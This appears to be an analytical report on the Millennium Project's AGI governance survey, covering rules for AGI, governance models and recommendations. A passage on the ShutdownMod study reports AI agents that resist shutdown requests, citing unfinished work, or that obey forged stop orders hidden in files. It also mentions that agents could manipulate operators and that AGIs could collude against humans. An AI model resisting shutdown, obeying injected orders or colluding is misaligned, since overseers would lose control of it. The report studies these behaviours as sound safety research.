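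California has started to regulate AI auditors through two laws from September 2026. The first sets up a framework for independent assessments, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The second creates a state registry of auditors and, according to the Transparency Coalition, forbids anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study on licensing auditors, so both states may require government approval for auditors before they require it for AI systems.

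The federal government's position is less clear. In July it was close to finishing a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, described the framework as voluntary but noted doubts about whether it was. By October the administration had a framework but had not published it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a draft Senate bill that would go further and let the federal government block unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws, possibly including Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

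## Ratings of shutdown, disclosure and other rules for the AGI itself

The remaining 18 requirements are mostly rules for the AGI itself, and participants rated them higher than the 23 requirements for institutions. The average top-two share is 58% for these 18 and 46% for the institutional requirements. Nine requirements in the survey have a share of 65% or more. Eight of them are rules for the AGI, and the other is the UN agency's ability to deter arms races.

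| Subject | Requirement | Top-two share |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Cannot turn off a human-controlled off-switch, or that of another AGI, or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| | Humans and automatic controls can turn off an AGI that violates its operating rules | 70% |
| | Cannot turn its own power switch, or those of other AGIs, on or off | 66% |
| | Proof of automatic shutdown if the AGI violates rules or guardrails | 65% |
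| Disclosure and influence | Must identify as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| | No subliminal or psychological techniques to manipulate humans | 68% |
| | Must specify that output comes from an AGI | 60% |
| Security | No operation or changes by unauthorised persons or machines | 73% |
| | No modification of historical data or records | 66% |
| Supervision | Monitoring for early signs of ASI | 59% |
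| | Built-in software that pauses the AGI after an unexpected action and starts an evaluation | 55% |
| | Criteria for when an AGI may act alone and when it should check with humans | 52% |
| | Ability to determine why the AGI requests an action, with its assumptions and limits | 41% |
| | Human supervision of self-improvement and self-replication | 41% |
| Values | Respect for Asimov's three laws of robotics | 60% |
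| | Reinforces human development instead of treating individuals as commodities | 51% |
| | Ability to distinguish how people act from how they should act | 45% |
| | "Rich self-reflective and compassionate capability" | 29% |

Most of the rules rated near the top forbid something, while those near the bottom tend to require abilities that are hard to define or measure. Some prohibitions may have scored well because they sound simpler than they are. For example, the ban on modifying records, read literally, would stop a hospital's AGI from correcting a wrong date of birth.

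### Similar rules with different ratings

Participants rated some ideas twice in different words, which roughly tests how stable the ratings are. In question 3, 74% gave a 9 or a 10 to the rule that an AGI must identify as AI. In question 5, only 60% gave those scores to the rule that it must specify that its output comes from an AGI. With about 180 raters, that is a difference of about 25 people, more than chance would normally produce.

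The whole gap between the two items could be due to different people rating them, but this is unlikely. If about 180 of the 229 respondents rated each list, at least 131 rated both, and at most 49 rated only the list in question 3 and 49 only the list in question 5. Suppose the 131 gave both items the same mark. To produce the whole gap, about 40 of the 49 other raters in question 3 would have had to give a high mark, compared with about 15 of the 49 in question 5.

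The wording is a better explanation, because a person could reasonably want a machine to identify itself as AI without wanting its output labelled. Identifying itself stops the machine from passing as a human on the telephone. Labelling output could also cover a letter that somebody drafted with an AGI and then rewrote.

European law also treats these as separate duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains that providers must design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one, and must mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Providers do not have to inform people where the AI is obvious to a reasonably observant person, and standard editing is exempt from the marking duty. Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, although systems already on the market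 had until 2 December to comply with the marking rules, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

The guidelines, which are not binding, go further than the survey's rule in some respects. Under them, an AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts should disclose whom it is acting for, and a notice hidden in the terms and conditions is not enough. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes disclosure as a common theme of the laws on "companion chatbots" that 12 US states have passed. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

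The order of the questions may also have affected the ratings. A respondent who had already given a 10 to the item on identifying as AI may have thought the later one redundant. Unlike question 3, question 5 was about UN certification, which may have put off people who distrust the UN. It cannot have put off everyone, because question 5 contains the highest-rated requirement in the survey.

The shares for the shutdown rules are closer together, at 75% for protecting a switch that humans control, 70% for a combination of human and automatic shutdown, and 65% for proof of automatic shutdown. This might mean that participants trusted people more than automatic controls, but chance could account for differences of five points, and the rules differ in other ways, such as the requirement for proof in the last one. The rule that an AGI cannot operate its own power switch (66%) seems to conflict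 with automatic shutdown if the automatic control is part of the AGI. One participant wanted to let an AGI turn itself off unless it was running critical infrastructure, and the Project's later recommendation to developers allows an exception for "some predetermined procedure".

The published data can't show which explanation is right. The survey report lists the items in order of their shares, so readers don't know where each one appeared in the questionnaire. Individual ratings would show whether the same people rated similar rules differently, but not why. The organisers would have had to vary wording and position between participants to separate their effects.

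### Shutting down a system that people depend on

Several participants worried about the consequences of using the off-switch. One thought it essential that an AGI have no kill switch for itself or others, because an unexpected shutdown in a health service could threaten lives. Another warned that even a pause could be destructive. A third suggested switching off individual modules, which would let a hospital stop an AGI from prescribing drugs but keep it monitoring patients. This would work only if the faulty part could be separated from the rest.

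A more general answer is to require hospitals and power grids to be able to operate without the AGI, just as many hospitals keep generators for power cuts. Without a fallback, a working off-switch may be useless because nobody will dare to press it. The survey had no item on such a requirement.

The participant who suggested switching off modules also pointed out that an attacker could use the off-switch or someone could trigger it by mistake. The rule against unauthorised operation, at 73%, partly addresses this, but it requires a way to tell who is giving the order. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks and recorded how each of seven models responded. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply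 in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The worst result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on a set of command-line tasks, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on every set.

Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. Biyani and colleagues also hid forged requests to stop in files that the agents had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had almost always complied with genuine requests, stopped for 26 of 32 forged ones, while Qwen stopped for none. An off-switch that works through messages to the AI therefore needs authentication, or it will tend to be either unreliable or easy to abuse.

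In tests based on recordings of real developers' work, 61% of the failures to comply came after the system had confirmed the signature. Some agents gave unfinished work as their reason. Even a valid signature can't show that an authorised operator is acting freely. One survey participant wanted operators and their families protected from bribery and threats, with salaries high enough to make bribes less tempting.

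These results are encouraging for the better models, but the tests measured only whether a model obeys a shutdown order it has already received. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would pass if it manipulated its operator into never giving the order. The survey's highest-rated rule is broader than these tests because it forbids an AGI to disable the switch or prevent human intervention. To test for such conduct, Biyani and colleagues suggest placing the shutdown mechanism where an agent could tamper with it.

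Harmless programming tasks are also weak evidence about emergencies. Before these tests came out, Thorstad (2026) argued in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that existing experiments were too limited to show that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The same caution applies to good results. Thorstad also argued that different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances, which supports the participants who wanted special treatment for critical services. A single rule for every AGI would be simpler to enforce, but it would apply equally to a hospital system and a video game.

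### Manipulation and ordinary persuasion

The ban on subliminal or psychological manipulation has a share of 68%, but participants disagreed about what it should cover. One noted that promoting healthy behaviour could count as manipulation. Another wanted the ban to also cover an AGI steering people by creating situations that limit their choices. A third pointed out that advertising, films and social media already use subliminal techniques. A fourth asked how people would know that something was persuading them subliminally, and suggested keeping psychology out of the material that models learn from. That would be hard, since novels and private letters also teach a good deal of psychology.

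The European Union has prohibited certain manipulative AI practices since 2 February 2025. The ban applies only when a practice distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant physical, psychological, financial or economic harm, according to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. The Commission's guidance also allows "lawful persuasion", which is transparent and respects individual autonomy, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025).

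This would probably satisfy the participant concerned about healthy behaviour, since an open reminder to exercise is neither secret nor harmful. It would disappoint the one who wanted a ban on all manipulation, because an AI could still secretly influence people in minor ways without breaking the law. Under the harm condition, investigators could look for harm as well as the AI's intentions, but they would still have to show that the AI's technique, and not something else, changed what a person did. The Project later added an exception for mutual consent to its own rule, with a weight-loss programme as the example.

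### Asimov's laws and compassion

Sixty percent of raters gave a 9 or a 10 to the requirement that an AGI respect the three laws Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his science fiction. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would cause such harm, and it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with protecting or obeying humans. One participant objected that the laws were a plot device, and that Asimov had repeatedly made fun of how inadequate and contradictory they were.

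The objection is sound, and the laws also conflict with the survey's most popular rule. If someone orders a hospital's AGI to shut down during an operation, the laws require it to refuse because the patient would come to harm, but the 75% rule forbids it from preventing human intervention. If the same people rated both items, at least 35% of them rated both highly.

Many raters may have taken the laws as shorthand for a harmless, obedient machine. But at least one participant applied them literally, arguing that an AI with the power to act against offenders would violate them. Glenn also took them seriously as a standard. In slides from December 2023, when the survey was still open, The Millennium Project (2023) listed them beside the values of UNESCO and the OECD as examples of what an AGI should align with.

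Compassion did much worse, at 29%. One participant favored it because an AGI, unlike a knife, can itself act, so its character matters as well as the user's intentions. Another replied that compassion varies between cultures and wanted measurable standards instead. Others objected that the word makes software sound human, and that a compassionate machine might be better at manipulation and deceit. Measurable standards would help auditors, but they might reward an AGI for sounding kind, which is easier to measure than whether it treats people well.

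One participant had a similar doubt about the ability to distinguish how people act from how they should act, and gave it a 7. Humans find this hard themselves, the participant argued, and an AGI learns from what humans have written.

### Auditing what happens inside an AGI

The longest objection in question 3 was to built-in audit software. The participant who wrote it drew on enactivism, a theory associated with the biologist Francisco Varela, in which thinking arises from a living being's activity in its surroundings. The participant argued that if the theory also applies to AGI, nobody can tell from outside what an idea inside the machine means, so it makes no sense to audit the machine's thoughts, though auditors can still judge its actions.

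This objection to the proposed software is weaker than it may seem, because the software would pause an AGI after an unexpected action, which auditors can observe. The objection matters more for the next step, in which the software works out why the action happened. It also matters for the 41% requirement that people be able to determine from an AGI's output why it requests an action.

The shutdown tests show that such explanations may reveal little. In one set of programming tasks, 52% of noncompliant responses contained no justification. Biyani and colleagues also caution that the reasons agents did give do not establish their underlying motives. An auditor who relied on an AGI's explanations would face the same difficulty, and the AGI might also have reason to conceal information.

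### Clear rules and the means of checking them

One participant gave all of question 3 higher marks than the two previous lists because its rules were "very clear and apply strictly to the AGI". The participant also thought limits built into the machine were more realistic and likely to reassure users sooner. Another attraction of such rules is that people can support them without trusting the UN, a foreign inspector or their own government.

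However, rules of behaviour depend on someone checking that an AGI follows them, for example by repeatedly testing whether it can disable its off-switch. The participants were much less enthusiastic about such checks. In question 5, 75% gave high marks to the off-switch rule but only 47% to unscheduled inspections and tests. If the same people rated both, at least 28% of them gave high marks to the rule but not to the inspections that could enforce it, although some of them may have given the inspections an 8.

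Other participants doubted that the rules could work in practice. One thought it almost impossible to write criteria that would cover every situation in which an AGI should consult a human. Another pointed out that built-in controls do little to stop developers who ignore the law.

One participant proposed relying less on the AGI's obedience by running it in a controlled environment where it could not alter its code, its training data or the security settings. Humans would have to approve any extra computing power or internet access for a specific purpose. The AGI could suggest improvements, which its developers would consider for the next release. Inspectors could examine each release before anyone used it, which would make most of the 18 rules far easier to check. But a system that could not edit its own code would not be an AGI by the study's definition.

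## Ratings of five global governance models, including a UN agency

Questions 7 to 11 of the survey were about who would govern AGI. Participants rated how effective each of five global models would be, based on a one-sentence description. The models were a TransInstitution assisted by narrow AIs, two versions of a UN agency, a network that produces an AGI nobody owns, and a set of internationally supervised computing centres for the most powerful chips.

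The table shows how many people chose each grade. The means count "very high" as 5 and "very low" as 1.

| Model | Very high | High | 50/50 | Low | Very low | Raters | High or very high | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransInstitution with narrow AIs | 30 | 60 | 54 | 27 | 8 | 179 | 50.3% | 3.43 |
| UN AGI agency that shares tasks with other bodies | 25 | 60 | 54 | 33 | 12 | 184 | 46.2% | 3.29 |
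| Decentralised AGI that no one owns | 30 | 54 | 57 | 26 | 20 | 187 | 44.9% | 3.26 |
| Supervised computing centres | 25 | 50 | 41 | 41 | 23 | 180 | 41.7% | 3.07 |
| UN agency with separate divisions for ANI and AGI | 25 | 53 | 63 | 26 | 23 | 190 | 41.1% | 3.16 |

### How firm the ranking is

The Millennium Project ranked the models by the share of people who rated them high or very high. It published 51% for the TransInstitution and 47% for the UN agency that shares tasks, but the counts work out to 50.3% and 46.2%. The published figures are higher because they add rounded percentages. For the TransInstitution, 16.8% and 33.5% were rounded to 17% and 34%, which add up to 51%. The error is less than a percentage point, but it overstates a majority of one, since 90 people rated the TransInstitution high or very high and 89 did not.

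By this share, the supervised computing centres rank fourth and the UN agency with two divisions ranks fifth. Ranking them by mean rating reverses the order, because the computing centres also received 15 more low or very low ratings than the agency did. The mean uses all five grades, but it treats the ambiguous "50/50" as the midpoint of the scale.

Much of the ranking could be due to chance. Even if the 179 raters had been a random sample, the margin of error on 50.3% would be about seven percentage points. For two separate random samples, the margin on the difference between the top and bottom models would be about ten points, which is more than the actual difference of nine. The mean ratings separate the models a little better. The TransInstitution leads the computing centres by 0.36 and the two-division agency by 0.27, which exceed the margins of about 0.24 and 0.23. Its leads over the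 other two models are too small to distinguish from chance.

These calculations treat the raters of each model as separate groups, but they were mostly the same people. At least 140 of the 229 respondents must have rated both the TransInstitution and the two-division agency. The true margin of error is smaller if people who liked one model tended to like the other, and larger if they tended to reject it. The individual answers would show which is true, but the Project has not published them. The panel was also self-selected, which a margin of error does not account for.

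Governments could combine several of these models, although the ranking makes them look like alternatives. For example, a single UN agency could have two divisions, leave some tasks to other bodies and also supervise computing centres. Participants rated each model separately, so the results do not show which one they would choose or whether they would prefer a combination.

Opinion was most divided on the computing centres, which 75 people rated high or very high and 64 rated low or very low. It was least divided on the TransInstitution, where the corresponding counts were 90 and 35. A government that wants a model few people oppose would learn more from the difference in low ratings than from the nine points between the top and bottom of the ranking.

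### A TransInstitution with narrow AIs

In the highest-rated model, governments, businesses, universities and civil society would jointly run a body that oversees AGI with the help of many narrow AIs. Each would implement specific requirements and report continually to the people in the body and to national AGI agencies. For example, one might check that AGIs identify themselves as AI, and another might look for unauthorised changes to their code. People would make the decisions, but the question did not specify how the members would divide the votes or whether the body could overrule a national agency.

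Glenn had earlier judged a TransInstitution potentially the most effective of seven models and the hardest to set up. Some participants agreed on both points. One expected this model, or something like it, to be adopted eventually, but only after a lot of education for UN and national leaders. Another liked the narrow AIs but thought deciding who belonged to the body might be harder than building the technology.

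The same participant wondered who could monitor millions of AGIs, and compared the job to one person being responsible for all the world's air traffic. The narrow AIs partly solve this problem, since they could handle routine cases and pass only the difficult ones to people. But people would then depend on the narrow AIs to recognise a difficult case. Another commenter doubted that they could, because they can measure well-defined indicators but cannot judge whether an AGI has violated an ethical principle. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The study counts generative AI as narrow, and a language model can at least read an AGI's conversations and flag possible manipulation for a person to review.

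One participant proposed that AGIs govern each other. Regulators would limit each AGI's wealth, property and speech, and require it to have basic ethical goals that override its owner's instructions. Developers would then build millions of AGIs, which would watch one another for bad behaviour. This would reduce the need for human inspectors, but it would only work if the AGIs didn't side with each other against humans. In the Millennium Project's Phase 1 report, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that they might, because AGIs that can read each other's code can predict whether the other will cooperate, and humans have no code for them to read.

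### Two versions of a UN agency

One of the UN models has an AGI agency as the main organisation and leaves some functions, which the question did not specify, to the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Development Programme. The telecommunications body could plausibly deal with technical standards, the WTO with trade in AI products, and the development programme with access for poorer countries. Governments control all of these organisations, so they would hold most of the power and decide how much influence companies and universities had.

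Supporters hoped for binding rules that would apply to both public and private organisations. One expected countries to trust this model more than any other, including a multi-stakeholder body. Critics called the existing institutions bureaucratic, politicised and "dangerously slow", and one thought few people would take the UN seriously. Dividing the work could make delays worse, since the agencies would have to agree with each other as well as with their members. One commenter suggested rules for handling disagreements and time limits for decisions, which would help with slow committees but wouldn't stop a government from ignoring the result.

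Other critics wanted to give the job to a new body of experts and futurists, or to a group of universities from every region and, if possible, every country. Either might act faster and attract less suspicion, but governments would have less reason to obey it.

In the other UN model, the agency would have two divisions, one for narrow AI, including frontier models (the most advanced systems of the day), and one only for AGI. A third of raters chose "50/50" for this model, a larger share than for any other. They may have seen little connection between an agency's departments and its effectiveness. One commenter thought the separation neither useful nor harmful.

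Most comments were about the boundary between the divisions. One participant found it clear, because narrow AIs are tools and AGIs are more like people. This participant argued that governments make laws about tools, but should consult AGIs and reach agreements with them. Others expected the definitions to keep changing, and predicted rivalry and confusion over which division was responsible for a new system. One thought the distinction would become irrelevant once AGI emerged.

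An answer to question 12 proposed a single division with experts on both kinds of AI. This seems better than the two-division model, in which responsibility for a frontier model that gained new abilities would pass to officials who had never examined it, just when regulators most needed to know it well.

### Decentralised AGI

In the decentralised model, AGI emerges from the interactions of many developers and organisations. Ben Goertzel explained in Phase 1 that AI programs in networks such as SingularityNET share data and pass tasks to one another. A program that needs help can find it elsewhere in the network, pay in cryptocurrency and receive a rating for competence. No institution would be in charge, and influence would probably go to whoever supplied the best programs or the most computing power.

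Supporters argued that if large models were open to everyone, AI would develop publicly and people could respond quickly to harmful uses. Two participants argued this in almost the same words, so one had probably read the other's comment. One of them also wanted governments to regulate applications, not the technology. A hospital that used an AGI to choose treatments would then be responsible for the results, whoever had built the system. This partly answers a critic who wrote that "no ownership means no accountability", but it does not cover an AGI that acts on its own, with no user to hold responsible.

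Another critic expected a kind of class system among AGIs. Open-source developers would produce many trustworthy AGIs with little individual power, while companies and governments would back numerous others with "colossal powers to act". Goertzel had argued in Phase 1 that people would use decentralised networks if the smartest systems ran on them. The critic's point is that the smartest systems may run elsewhere, because large organisations have far more money and computers. A decentralised network can prevent power from concentrating only if it keeps up with these organisations, and the survey question gave no reason to think it would.

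The ratings for the decentralised model are the hardest to interpret. Several commenters thought decentralised development would happen anyway, which is a forecast rather than a judgement of how well it would work. "Effective" could also mean effective at producing AGI or at keeping it safe. Some of the 84 people who rated the model high may have considered it likely without thinking it desirable.

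### Supervised computing centres

In the survey's version of Yudkowsky's chip plan, all countries that joined a treaty would have equal access to the supervised centres. The supervisors would be very powerful, because they could refuse to let a dangerous training run start. Host countries would also have an advantage, since they could seize the centres. One participant raised a milder version of this problem, asking what would happen if a local law, such as the US Patriot Act, required access.

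Supporters thought the plan could provide a kind of guarantee, and one wanted to add quantum computers. The critics had several different objections.

- Companies would lose potential profits, and governments would have to hand over their own systems to a third party.
- The centres would be an attractive target for hackers, so the UN would need the best computer security in the world.
- Countries outside the treaty could build an unregulated AGI.
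- It was too late to define "most powerful" or enforce the definition, and governments would do better to track chip sales, shipments and energy use.
- Anyone with a good gaming computer could already develop AI, and as computers improved, anyone could develop an AGI.

If the last objection is right, the plan cannot work at all. However, the objection did not hold for the most advanced AI, which only a small number of companies had the computing power and other resources to develop, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The participant could still turn out to be right if algorithms improve.

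Later proposals deal with some of the other objections. The website for Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares includes a draft treaty. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, as long as their own government and an international body monitored them. Only smaller collections of chips might have to move, and their owners could still use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Companies would keep their property but could not train whatever they liked. Computing power would also be less concentrated than in a few new data centres, which would reduce the damage that one hacker or host government could do.

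The later plans also limit what people could do with powerful chips, whereas the survey's version promised equal access to them and mentioned no such limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the number of calculations used in AI training and ban or limit dangerous research. Inspectors would verify the training caps by tracking chips and checking their use. The 2023 ratings are a poor guide to support for such a plan. Some critics of the survey's version might welcome private ownership, while some supporters may have wanted equal access so they could build AGI sooner.

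### The participants' own models

In question 12, participants described a model they thought would work. The Millennium Project printed nearly 40 answers without summarising them, because it considered them too "rich and extensive". Many were adaptations of existing systems.

| Type | Who would make or enforce the rules | What the international body would do |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Each country, with its own licences, inspections and penalties | The UN coordinates |
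| Medicines | Licensing agencies, which can revoke approval | The World Health Organization monitors and reports |
| Health | Regions and countries, which add standards of their own | Sets some common standards |
| Standards bodies | Accredited state organisations, in one version | Sets standards or certifies AGI |
| Nuclear arms control | A treaty system with tougher sanctions than for nuclear weapons | Makes sure that every country signs |
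| Subsidiarity | Citizens, civil society and states | Intervenes only where they cannot regulate themselves |
| No workable model yet | Nobody, until AGI is mature | Tracks the technology and tries out certification |

In most of these models, countries do the enforcing and an international body coordinates them or sets standards. None of the survey's five models clearly offered this arrangement. The closest equivalent was UN certification of national licensing, but it appeared only in the earlier questions, where participants rated its parts separately. The survey therefore did not measure support for the type of model that participants often proposed when they could write their own.

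Some comparisons filled gaps in the requirements. The supporter of the aviation model pointed out that authorities test and license pilots and mechanics as well as approving parts. Applied to AGI, this would mean licensing the people who operate and repair it. The supporter of the medicines model wanted strict conditions of use that divide responsibility between producer and user, including for damage to other people. This is more useful than the survey's item on liability, which did not specify who should pay.

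One participant proposed subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should act only when lower ones can't manage, and wanted the UN agency to be a "facilitator and supporter". Another argued that no country should be free to develop AGI without global oversight. If one country's AGI could harm everyone, other countries could not protect themselves by regulating at home, so subsidiarity itself would require a strong international agency for that risk. It would still leave matters such as AGI in schools to each country.

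Two participants designed almost the same institution. Each would have a governing board of governments and intergovernmental or other organisations, advised by a council of technical experts and a council of software developers. One design also had an independent board of evaluators from around the world. The main difference from a TransInstitution is that industry would advise but not help to govern. This would give companies less opportunity to weaken the rules, but also less reason to cooperate.

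Another respondent proposed that no country have a veto in the agency and that its rules expire after a set time. Expiry dates suit a technology that changes quickly. Majority voting would prevent a single country from blocking action, but the United States and China might not join an agency that could outvote them, and few rules for AGI would matter much without those two countries.

### Whether the UN could enforce anything

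Participants disagreed most sharply in their comments about enforcement. In the most detailed objection, one participant listed land mines, biological and chemical weapons, nuclear proliferation and drugs as cases in which monitoring and enforcement had proved difficult. The participant argued that inspectors could at least examine those things physically, whereas AGI would be much harder to inspect. In its summary, the Project added that the UN had been unable to enforce pledges to reduce greenhouse gases.

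The Project replied that "most" participants recognised the common existential threat of unregulated AGI, so some form of global governance would be necessary, with enforcement at the national level. But the survey had no question about a common threat, and only a few of the printed comments mention one. The reply also does not address the critics' doubt that global governance would work, since such governance could be necessary and still fail.

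The former OECD expert in Phase 1 gave a better version of the argument, saying that a shared interest in avoiding extinction is the strongest reason for rival powers to cooperate. A government that lays land mines gains a military advantage, and most of the harm falls on other people, whereas an uncontrollable AGI would also endanger the government that built it. But the expert thought countries would need complete confidence that nobody else could cheat, which is far more than any arms treaty has achieved.

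Climate change is a harder case for this argument, because it is also a shared threat and countries have still failed to keep their pledges to cut emissions. AGI might be easier to govern for two reasons. Few organisations can build the most advanced AI, whereas almost everyone causes emissions. Cutting emissions also means replacing power stations, cars and heating that people already use, while governments could forbid an AGI before anyone depended on it. On the other hand, scientists can measure the warming so far, but governments disagree about whether AGI threatens them at all.

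The other precedents have a more mixed record than the critics suggested. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. But a partial success like this would be of little use if the former OECD expert was right that a single uncontrollable superintelligence could cause extinction. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. Similar absences from an AGI treaty would be worse, because two of these countries lead AGI development.

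Inspectors can physically check chips, which partly answers the objection about inspection. The United Nations brief lists several things they can verify now or could soon, including how much computing power a developer has, where it is, and whether the developer uses it to train models or to run them. These checks would not show what an AGI intends to do, but they could reveal a large training run that a government had promised not to allow, which is the kind of cheating a treaty most needs to detect.

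Denying countries advanced chips could also serve as a penalty that does not depend on UN police. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and that uncertified countries be unable to import advanced chips. The draft treaty on Yudkowsky's website would also deny chips to countries that did not join. Exporting countries would enforce the penalty, which fits the Project's preference for national enforcement and one participant's suggestion of economic incentives. The penalty would put little pressure on the exporters or on a country able to make its own chips.

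Some participants wanted the UN to have a smaller role. One thought it could build consensus and set international standards but was not equipped, as currently organised, to monitor and enforce rules worldwide. This participant thought agreement on the rules would itself be "a substantial achievement" and suggested that an international review court might impose sanctions or seek compensation for the most damaging violations. Such a court would suit harm that someone can repair or pay for, but it would act too late to prevent a disaster on the scale that the Project's argument assumes.

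Another participant expected AGI to emerge first from unregulated military research and concluded that no UN agency would be effective. Chip inspections could address this problem only if they included military computing centres, which governments would be least willing to open to foreigners.

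## How the ratings became recommendations, scenarios and a book

The Millennium Project's April 2024 survey report opens with an executive summary for people who make decisions about AGI or advise those who do. In it, the Millennium Project sorted its recommendations by who would have to act on them, with 11 for developers, 12 for governments, 11 for the UN and four for users. Three recommendations appear on two lists each, so 35 are distinct.

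### The recommendations and the ratings behind them

Developers would mostly build rules into the machine. They would prove that it is safe, make it pause after unexpected actions and stop it from altering historical records. Governments would license AGIs after an independent audit, order unscheduled inspections and write liability laws. The UN would certify the licensing procedures and watch for early signs of superintelligence. Users would keep logs and prevent unauthorised people or machines from operating the AGI. The Project also applied the ban on psychological manipulation to users. This makes sense for an advertiser who uses an AGI to influence customers, but users can do little about an AGI that manipulates them.

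The ratings had almost no effect on what went into the lists. The Project stated no minimum rating for inclusion, and the 35 recommendations cover 36 of the survey's 41 requirements. Seventeen of those 36 have a top-two share below 50%. The first item on the UN's list, learning from three weapons treaties, had the lowest share in the survey, 28%. Real-time audits by built-in software and a compassionate AGI, both at 29%, are on the developers' list. The log of use, at 33%, is on two lists.

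The Project left out five requirements.

| Requirement missing from the recommendations | Top-two share |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot turn off a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| Humans and automatic controls can turn off an AGI that violates its operating rules | 70% |
| Proof of automatic shutdown if the AGI violates rules or guardrails | 65% |
| Clear distinction between governing AGI and governing ANI | 49% |
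| Continual monitoring by an independent body like the IPCC | 38% |

These five have an average share of 59%, compared with 50% for the 36 that the Project included. Three of the five are about shutdown, including the highest-rated requirement in the survey. The closest recommendation is that an AGI should not turn its own power switch, or another AGI's, on or off "without some predetermined procedure". This would not forbid an AGI from stopping a person who tried to use the switch, and no recommendation requires a switch. A developer could follow all 11 recommendations and still deliver an AGI that people could not turn off. Whoever condensed the lists may have thought that the power-switch rule covered the three shutdown requirements.

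There is a good case for including ideas with low ratings, because a policy Delphi is meant to give decision-makers every serious option, including unpopular ones. A 50% cut-off would also have left a gap in the Project's scheme by removing national licensing (39%) and the certification of licensing procedures with continuous audits (44%). Developers would then have had to prove their systems safe with no licensing authority to judge the proof.

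But readers will naturally take a list of recommendations as the panel's verdict. The Project fairly described the items as "potential" regulations that "should be considered", but put them under a heading that calls them recommendations. The same summary gives percentages for the five governance models but not for the requirements, so an official who reads only the summary can't tell that 29% of raters gave compassion a high mark, or that a rule that 75% rated highly is missing. Printing the percentage beside each item would have shown which ones had little support without removing any minority ideas. The case for including those ideas also doesn't justify the omissions, since lists with room for an idea at 28% had room for one at 75%.

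The Project reworded some requirements, a few of them in line with participants' comments. One survey item would have put UN software in every AGI, but the Project recommends only that the UN "consider" developing it for certified ones. Self-replication still requires human supervision, but self-improvement now requires only guidelines, which partly meets one participant's request to separate the two. The Project also went beyond what participants rated by adding information warfare to the item on deterring arms races and changing the convention on AGI to one on AI.

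Two months later, The Millennium Project's *Briefing Sheet on Governaning AGI* (2024) used the study to support requests for action. It called for draft text to authorise a national licensing system, and for NIST, the American standards agency, to prepare simulations that would test an AGI's safety before licensing. Licensing was one of the lower-rated requirements, and none of the 41 requirements mentioned simulations, although Gabriel Mukobi had suggested them in Phase 1. The sheet also recommended Phase 2 as an aid to thinking through the issues, which describes more accurately what the survey can do.

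### How "effective" became "most likely"

The highest-rated governance model, the TransInstitution assisted by narrow AIs, appeared again in September 2024 in The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), which announced a letter with 230 signatories. The announcement describes a "multi-stakeholder, hybrid (AI and human) governance system" as the one "rated the most likely" to keep current and future AI in line with human rights and well-being.

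The model did have the highest share, but the ratings don't support the rest of the description. Participants judged how effective the model would be, and the question did not mention human rights or well-being. A participant could expect a body to be good at preventing accidents but careless about privacy. The question also concerned the governance of AGI, not of current AI. Participants rated each model separately and did not choose the most likely one. An accurate description would be that about half the raters expected this model to be highly effective, slightly more than for any other.

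The announcement used the result to support a letter whose proposals could lead to a specialised UN agency. The survey's two UN agency models came second and last by the Project's own ranking, but a reader of the announcement would assume that the survey had favoured such an agency.

### From the draft to the 2026 volume

On 26 July 2024, The Millennium Project (2024) described the survey report as still in preparation, so the April version was a draft. The Project then published Phases 1 and 2 in full in *State of the Future 20.0*, which was due out in mid-September. In August 2025 the academic publisher De Gruyter published Glenn's book *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. On 15 August 2026 the Project released its own 169-page volume, *Future AI–AGI: Issues, Governance, Scenarios*, which covers all three phases.

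The survey material changed little in the book, which keeps the same 12 questions in the same order and the executive summary of recommendations. The book also contains material from outside the study, including a scenario for 2050, "If Humans Were Free", from the Project's earlier research on work and technology. The book's last part recommends actions under five headings, including education and the arts. According to The Millennium Project's *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035*, the earlier research produced 90 actions under the same five headings. The book's advice on work therefore almost certainly comes from that research rather than from the AGI survey.

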